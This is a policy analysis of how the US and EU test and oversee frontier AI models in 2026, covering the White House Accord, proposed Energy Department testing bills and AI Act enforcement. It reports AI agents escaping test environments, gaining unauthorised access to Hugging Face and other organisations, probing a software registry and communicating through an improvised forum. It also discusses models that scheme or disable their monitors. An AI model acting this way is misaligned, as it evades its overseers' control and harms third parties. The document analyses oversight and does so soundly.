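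Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Under the Accord, the companies check their own models through four layers of control, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and agreed dates for each layer, CNA reported.

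| Layer | What the companies promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and in use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
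| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the internal team and the auditor | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates improve on a pledge that had none, because anyone can now ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. But they only cover setting up the controls, so a company could meet every deadline without its models becoming safer. None of the reported milestones requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or to delay a model if the auditor objects. The companies have not fully defined the "critical areas" that their internal controls will monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Semafor.

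Another difficulty is that the auditors may not be independent, since each company hires and pays its own. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them altogether. Companies also hire and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires a listed company to have one and sets rules for the audit. The Accord mentions legislation only as something that might make sense "over time".

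Crowell & Moring also raised the risk that the signatories' promise to meet regularly to establish standards could conflict with antitrust law, as agreements between competitors on how to develop their products can. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement between AI companies to "pace" development. If companies become more cautious about talking to each other, a statute that set the requirements would protect them better than a voluntary pledge.

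The Accord also leaves the purpose of government testing unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government evaluators play if the largest companies are building their own evaluation systems and hiring outside firms. A good answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge and don't depend on the developer for their income. But the administration has not said how the auditors' work should fit with CAISSI's.

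### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal policy on AI. Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

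The Force took its first action before it had formally met. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. In response, the Force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the industry. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

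It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. El Cronista found nothing in the published material that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord, but its members have considerable powers in their other jobs. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate companies under consumer protection law, and the Pentagon is an important customer. Companies therefore have reason to heed the warning, even though the Force has no evident authority to stop a model.

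On 15 October the Force adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The Force also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Sacks, who objected to the 90-day draft in May, now serves on the president's technology advisory council, according to the Associated Press.

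Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton will run a working group on the Accord together with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office asked developers to withhold models from AISI. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan.

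The reporting system could become the most valuable part of the Force's work. Tests before release can only sample a model's behaviour, while company reports would cover behaviour that no tester thought to look for. But a company that reports honestly may attract more criticism than a rival that keeps quiet, so voluntary reporting works best if the government can discover incidents by other means. Trump's attitude may not help. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

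### CAISSI's troubles

While the White House built these new arrangements, the government's testing centre, CAISI, lost two directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reported that observers attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also acts as director.

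In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The centre continues to test models and issue guidance, for example on incidents. But without published results for particular models, outsiders cannot compare a developer's claims with the government's findings.

Officials may have good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help an attacker, and results based on classified knowledge may have to stay classified. But AISI tests many of the same models and publishes its main findings without the most dangerous details, so these risks justify editing the American reports but are a weak reason to withhold them entirely.

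The centre's influence is hard to judge from outside. Transformer noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may not have been allowed to describe what it found. There is better evidence about its influence on the government's own decisions. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the government blocked it, but according to Transformer the results had little effect on what happened.

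In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not respond to the news agency's specific questions about CAISSI.

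AISI has continued to publish unflattering findings since it moved to the Cabinet Office, so closeness to political leaders is not necessarily a problem. CAISI's position is more worrying because, in addition to the informal reporting, its director was dismissed and it stopped publishing assessments. Fears of political control would be much less convincing if the centre resumed publishing them, including some that embarrassed an American company.

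The Associated Press put CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer reported that AISI has almost six times as much. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counted only the $10 million a year that CAISSI is allocated. Transformer also included a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings CAISSI's total for 2026 to about $15 million. Both ratios imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year. Transformer also reported that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI.

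CAISSI still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer. They include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one of the companies it tests finds its work useful. Members of Congress have proposed increasing its budget and establishing it in law, but so far the centre depends on yearly funding and the administration's goodwill.

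### How far the American mandates cover misalignment

CAISI's mandate allows it to test for misalignment but does not require it. Its agreements concern "national security-related capabilities and risks". A model that breaks into computer systems without instructions could be a risk to national security, so the centre could run propensity tests under the existing agreements. Christiano's background suggests it has the expertise. But nobody has to act if the centre doesn't run these tests, and since the halt in publication the public has had no way of knowing whether it does.

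Executive Order 14409 covers models based on their cyber capabilities alone and does not address misalignment. A model that regularly ignored its instructions and tried to switch off the software monitoring it would not be a covered frontier model if it were mediocre at hacking. The benchmark measures hacking ability, which matters for loss of control, but not whether a model would hack without being instructed to. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as making models reflect human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

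A separate memorandum, which Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These are qualities that a misaligned model lacks. The requirement doesn't affect a model that a company sells only to the public.

The Accord is the American arrangement that deals most directly with misalignment. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA, the companies' internal controls will "monitor the alignment of models" to keep them from accessing systems in unexpected ways. The companies' staff and auditors, not the government, will do this monitoring. The science advisers' report on "model control and accountability" could recommend that CAISSI or another agency take on the task, and Clayton has said that the Force will consider what Congress could do. For now, no federal body has a duty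 to test frontier models before public release to see whether they will follow instructions.

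## The Energy Department: nuclear expertise and a proposed mandatory test

A bill from two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require AI developers to take part in testing run by the Energy Department. The department maintains America's nuclear weapons through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and oversees the national laboratories. The argument for giving it this role is that people who already guard some of the world's most dangerous secrets are well placed to test the most dangerous models. The full version of this position is that a model should have to pass the department's test before release, but the senators' bill only requires developers to take part.

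### What the department does now

The Energy Department already helps other agencies test models. The U.S. Department of Commerce lists it among the agencies with which CAISI is to develop evaluation methods and test models, and specialists from across government also contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce. The Energy Department's NNSA specializes in nuclear weapons and radiological weapons, or dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government were evaluating risks to "highly classified information, like nuclear information". She has proposed a bill that would put a formal team in charge of evaluating these risks, which suggests that the current work depends on informal arrangements.

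Only people with security clearances can judge some of a model's answers. If a model gives a figure for the size of a weapon component, a university physicist could probably tell if it was absurd, but only someone with access to the secret figure could tell whether a plausible answer was correct. The grade has to stay secret too, because if the NNSA told a developer which of five answers was correct, it would give away part of the design. A developer may therefore learn that its model has a problem without learning what the problem is, and may have to block a whole area of questions to keep one fact from getting out. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, has said that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

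The laboratories also have a large staff and a great deal of computing power. According to a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, the 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and the NNSA uses classified computing systems to maintain the nuclear stockpile. These systems could run classified tests of models, but they are also used for other work, and it is unclear how much of their time, if any, goes to testing frontier models.

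In August 2026 NIST and the department's Office of Science signed a memorandum of understanding on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. According to NIST, the two agencies will work together in areas such as biotechnology, quantum science and the design of new materials. The announcement doesn't mention testing frontier models. A separate memorandum between the Energy and Commerce Departments did cover AI safety and gave the 17 laboratories a role in large-scale model testing, according to BABL AI's *Under the NIST, the DOE and DOC Partner to Strengthen AI Safety*.

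Probably none of this work tests for misalignment, because questions about weapon design and attempts to get past a model's refusals are not propensity tests. In autumn 2026, the government issued guidance on AI agents that act without instruction. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI developed it with the NSA and CISA. The Energy Department was not among the authors.

Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, in July. The bill would have the national laboratories test whether advanced models reveal sensitive nuclear information, bypass their guardrails or behave deceptively, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). It would apply only to companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI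 over the previous five years, as KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reported.

### The Risk Evaluation Act, clause by clause

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a much broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), on 29 September 2025. It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

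The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. A supercomputer that does a billion billion operations a second would need just over three years to do that many. A company counts as a developer, and takes on the bill's duties, as soon as it takes steps to start such a training run. The duties also apply to a company that substantially modifies someone else's model. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but only an act of Congress could bring it into effect.

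Each developer would have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary the materials needed to run it. These may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software used to run the model, and details of its architecture and training. Testers could then study a closed model as thoroughly as an open-weight one and search its training data for material on weapons. AISI and CAISI, by contrast, see only what developers choose to show them.

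The programme would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill counts the following as adverse incidents:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- scheming behaviour;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the government turns the system into a weapon;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
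- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets;
- an attempt at any of these.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very wide. It includes any case in which a system acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes a safety constraint without permission, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown. It also includes any other unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity. A chatbot that answered in French after its operator told it to use English would meet the definition, even though the operator would still be in control of it. Most of the list describes misalignment, which can lead to a loss of control but usually doesn't. Scheming is defined more narrowly as deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding what the system can do or trying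 to avoid being shut down.

Such loose definitions would be a poor basis for banning a model, but they do less harm in a programme that collects data. They would also require a federal agency to test for misalignment, which no current American arrangement requires. The clause on labour markets is harder to defend, since testers can't predict a model's effect on employment by examining it.

The central clause prohibits anyone from deploying a covered system in interstate or foreign commerce unless they take part in the programme and hand over the required materials. "Deploy" means giving access to anyone outside the developer, including by releasing the weights openly. A company could therefore use a model internally without breaching the ban, but it would still have to take part in the programme.

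A violation would cost at least $1 million a day. If a company released a model on 1 March but joined the programme and handed over the requested materials only on 31 March, it would owe at least $30 million for the 30 days. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the daily fine as high enough to hurt even the largest companies, but the minimum may not be. For a company that had invested $2 billion in AI, the smallest that the ATOMIC Act would cover, $30 million is 1.5 per cent of that investment, and it might pay that to release a month before a rival. The bill sets no maximum, so the deterrent would depend on how much more than the minimum the authorities demanded. The bill also contains no procedure for withdrawing a model. If the company had released the weights openly on 1 March, complying on 31 March would end the daily fine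 but would not remove copies that others had already downloaded.

Suppose the company complies in full before release, and the testers find that the model repeatedly tries to disable the software that monitors it. The department would send the company a formal report of the risks and could recommend ways to contain them. The company could then release the model the same day, because complying with the bill means cooperating with the testers, whatever they find. The bill's text contains no safety criteria that a model must meet, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described it as banning deployment until a model meets "required safety criteria".

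The bill leaves the pass mark to a later plan. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to include recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline how to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

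If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have only 270 days to test models, draw lessons and design a permanent system. The bill authorises no money for any of this work.

### The case for it, and the objections

Hawley and Blumenthal argue that companies cannot be trusted to test their own products. Blumenthal said that AI companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public" and often lacked basic testing, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. He wanted a federal body "on the lookout" for threats, Axios reported in *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. A year later, in a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, the senators wrote that recent attacks by swarms of AI agents had removed any lingering doubt about what such agents could do, and that "Industry-led evaluations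 are not enough", as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

The bill's statement of purposes contains a less prominent but probably better argument. Congress doesn't yet know which rules for frontier models would work, and evidence from compulsory tests would help it choose. Voluntary testing provides poorer evidence because the developers with most to hide can opt out. This argument explains why the bill requires so much information and imposes so few conditions on release. It also answers the complaint that the government would be regulating before it understands the technology.

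An obvious objection to the bill is that it could make model weights easier to steal. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. The bill would let the Secretary demand the weights of every covered model, so one department could hold the most valuable assets of several rival companies, but it has no clause on how to protect them. Defenders can reply that the department has guarded nuclear weapon designs for decades, that its classified computers may be more secure than a company's own network, and that the bill allows the Secretary to request materials but doesn't require it. These are good replies, but they rely on the department's discretion. The ATOMIC Act handles the problem better because it provides for secure access and includes protections for trade secrets. S. 2938 could easily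 add a similar clause.

Critics also worry about speed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome AI rules, as Solender reported. Because S. 2938 has no pass mark, a developer wouldn't have to wait for a good result, or perhaps for any result. But it would have to satisfy every request for materials before releasing the model, and the bill doesn't limit how many requests the department can make or how long it can spend on them. A slow or hostile official could therefore delay a release without ever rejecting a model. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would limit such delays by giving the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and permitting deployment if the government didn't finish in time, according to MeriTalk. It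 would also be stricter than S. 2938, because developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

The Energy Department is also one of the government's main promoters of AI. It leads the Genesis Mission with a White House office and in partnership with industry, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Other Transaction Agreement for Advancing the Genesis Mission* (2026). OpenAI has signed a memorandum with the department about further work and has already deployed its models in the national laboratories. The department's 2027 budget request makes AI advances a priority and moves $1.2 billion to a new office for AI and quantum technology, though a House spending bill gave that office no money, according to the House Science Committee. Officials who depend on a company's models for their flagship programme may be reluctant to report that the models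 are dangerous.

Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Energy Department later inherited the commission's weapons and research work. Supporters of the bill can reply that moving the tests elsewhere wouldn't remove the conflict, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. They can also argue that the Energy Department has a strong interest in knowing whether AI models are safe, because it runs them in its own laboratories. A reasonable compromise would be to give the tests to the NNSA, a semi-autonomous agency within the department, as the ATOMIC Act proposes. But this would suit nuclear questions better than questions about labour markets or civil liberties, on which weapons scientists have no special expertise.

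Biometric Update noted that developers are learning to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the bill's 10^26 threshold. The Secretary could propose a better definition, but Congress would have to enact it, which might take longer than developing the next model. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford University has also warned that testing before deployment is important but not enough, and wants companies to report harmful events afterwards. S. 2938 defines an adverse incident in detail but doesn't require anyone to report one. That omission is surprising after the events of 2026, and the bill's sponsors could easily fix it.

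### The bill's prospects and the idea of moving CAISSI

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and almost a year later its sponsors were still asking for a vote. Johnson had indicated that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasted until after the November elections. President Trump suggested he would not sign a bill setting new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

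In September, Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a different plan, which would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Cruz chairs the committee that received S. 2938, and that committee oversees the Commerce Department, as Reuters pointed out. Its members would lose influence if another department ran the tests, which may be one reason the Energy proposal has made so little progress.

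In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This improves the chances of some kind of mandatory testing, but S. 2938 will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless it passes first. If the sponsors reintroduce it, they will probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

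A less ambitious way to use the department's expertise would be to move CAISI there. Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department because they were concerned that the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth could conflict with the centre's safety work, according to two people who described the discussions to Transformer. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The centre's staff know how to test models for cyber risks and have experience with misalignment, which the nuclear laboratories may lack.

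However, the move would not give CAISSI any new powers. Developers could still refuse to work with it, and reorganising it could unsettle the small group of experts who make it useful. Transformer did not expect a move soon. A bill before the House calls for a study of whether CAISSI should leave NIST, but only to go elsewhere within the Commerce Department. The centre's informal reporting to the White House, which the Associated Press described, has since brought it closer to the president but not to the Energy Department.

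Congress could also let CAISSI use the laboratories without moving it. The bipartisan Future of AI Innovation Act would create testbeds run jointly by NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The testbeds would use the national laboratories to evaluate what AI systems can and cannot do. But the bill's sponsors intend the standards to be voluntary, so the government would get better equipment but no right to access the models.

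## The European Union: a regulator that can demand access and restrict models

Hawley and Blumenthal want to legally require American developers to open their models to the government, as the European Union already does. The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting mainly through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, examine a model, have it restricted or withdrawn, and fine its developer. The rules reflect the view that a government's access to models, and its power to act on what it finds, must be based on law.

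### The case for legal powers

Before August the AI Office depended on goodwill, as AISI still does. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that once the Office's powers took effect, requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

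The hacking incidents of summer 2026 provide the best evidence for her argument. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. A tester without legal powers would have had to rely on the companies to volunteer more.

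The AI Act also covers companies that would never volunteer, because it applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent its first requests to firms in the US, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen says the Act gives innovators "legal certainty while protecting the public interest", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. She has a point about legal certainty, because a developer can read the Act and challenge a decision in court, whereas the White House has not published its voluntary framework.

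Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall dangerous models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose", and officials say the rules have already made developers hand over information, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Regnier declined to give details, so outsiders can judge what the rules allow much better than what they have achieved.

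### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act reserves its strictest rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These models have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and could therefore cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, so it covers more models.

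A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model during its training. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model. But, as with the American bill, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The Act deals with this problem better because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states object, whereas the American bill would leave any change to Congress.

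An open licence does not exempt a model from the rules on systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, advises developers to check which of their models qualify for this transition. The exception matters less each month, because the leading companies have since released newer models.

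### What developers must do themselves

Most of the testing under the AI Act falls to the developers. Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it;
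- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyber-attacks.

The British and American institutes test models themselves, while the AI Office mostly checks whether companies have tested theirs properly. This lets a small office supervise many models, and the companies pay for the testing. But a developer has little reason to look hard for a problem that could delay its own product.

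The duty to report serious incidents has already caused difficulty. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had apparently tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report on the incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

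OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not another incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv inferred that the company might be reading "serious" narrowly, and noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This is a significant weakness for detecting loss of control, because a definition based on harm may not require anyone to report an agent that leaves its test environment without doing damage, even though that is an early warning.

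### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act sets out these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the law.

The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The possible causes it lists for loss of control include misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. A developer therefore cannot satisfy the code by testing only for hacking and weapons knowledge.

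The code requires the developer to describe scenarios in which the model could cause the harm, for example by copying itself to an outside server and continuing to run there. The developer must then test the model, eliciting its capabilities at least as fully as a determined misuser could, and guard against the model deceiving its testers or deliberately doing badly. The code counts both propensities and capabilities as sources of risk, so the assessment must consider whether the model could evade oversight and whether it tends to.

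The developer also has to define levels of risk in advance, say which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin because the tests may be wrong. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model, with exceptions such as when the developer can't find any who are qualified. The developer documents all of this in a model report for the AI Office.

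This is the most detailed treatment of misalignment in the official arrangements described so far. Its main weakness is that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. There is no agreed threshold for loss of control, so the AI Office could easily fault a developer that had run no tests but would find it much harder to show that a developer had accepted too much risk.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. In summer 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A separate code with a similar name, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories, but signing it does not show how a company handles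 loss of control.

### The AI Office's powers, from request to fine

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documentation a developer must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, as Fortune (2026) reported, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. These measures could uncover, for example, a warning that managers ignored.

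Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The article doesn't expressly mention a version of the model without safeguards, which testers need to measure dangerous capabilities. The office would probably have to argue that such a version is an appropriate technical means of access, and a developer might dispute that.

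An evaluation may follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that an unclassified model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give reasons and describe the facts. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but ignoring a written warning from its own scientific advisers would be awkward. By early December there was no public sign that the panel had sent an alert.

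Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model repeatedly tries to disable the software that monitors it. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to fix the problem. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to restrict the model's internet access, for example, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the Commission can ask it to take the model off the European market.

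The Act calls these "requests", but under Article 101 a developer can face a fine for ignoring one, breaking its duties under the Act, giving misleading information or denying access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, it would be €15 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is only €3 million.

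Most companies would probably avoid openly defying the regulator of one of their largest markets, but a rich company might decide that a release was worth a €600 million fine, particularly if a rival was about to overtake it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

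### What the Commission has done since August

So far the Commission has mainly used the first of these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak had already reported the requests on 26 August.

The Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models, whether they allow independent outside evaluation, and how they monitor models after release. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of, as Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq. Headlines about 30 companies under scrutiny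 therefore overstate how many had to answer safety questions. The Commission named none of the recipients. Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's breaches, including whether these had affected organisations in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The two companies replied on 24 November, KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported. In early December Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

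By then the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation, a restriction or a fine under the new rules. This is not surprising after four months, because it must establish the facts before it can punish anyone. Still, the requests seem to have been more than a formality. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the regulator, says that supervision was very cooperative before August and that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

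### Few testers, slow steps and no approval before release

The AI Office employed more than 140 people when Virkkunen answered the parliamentary question, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The New Indian Express later put the total at around 125, perhaps because it counted differently. Fortune reported that in July the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Benifei says the office has nowhere near enough staff for the risks, and he wants it to have more technical staff and operational independence.

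The Commission can reply that developers do most of the testing, and that it can draw on the Scientific Panel, outside evaluators and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. This reply is reasonable for routine supervision but less convincing for a disputed case, where the office would have to show that a company with far more engineers had misjudged its own model. More technical staff would help the office do this in a way that stronger legal powers would not.

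The procedure also moves more slowly than the technology. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and the Commission was still reading the company's answers in December. A formal investigation could easily outlast the model's commercial life. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down one model and is using another. He thinks regulators should focus on preventing the next incident and clarify which measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has solved its safety problems. Binding commitments under Article 93 could include such measures, and they would be much quicker than a fine that has to withstand a court challenge.

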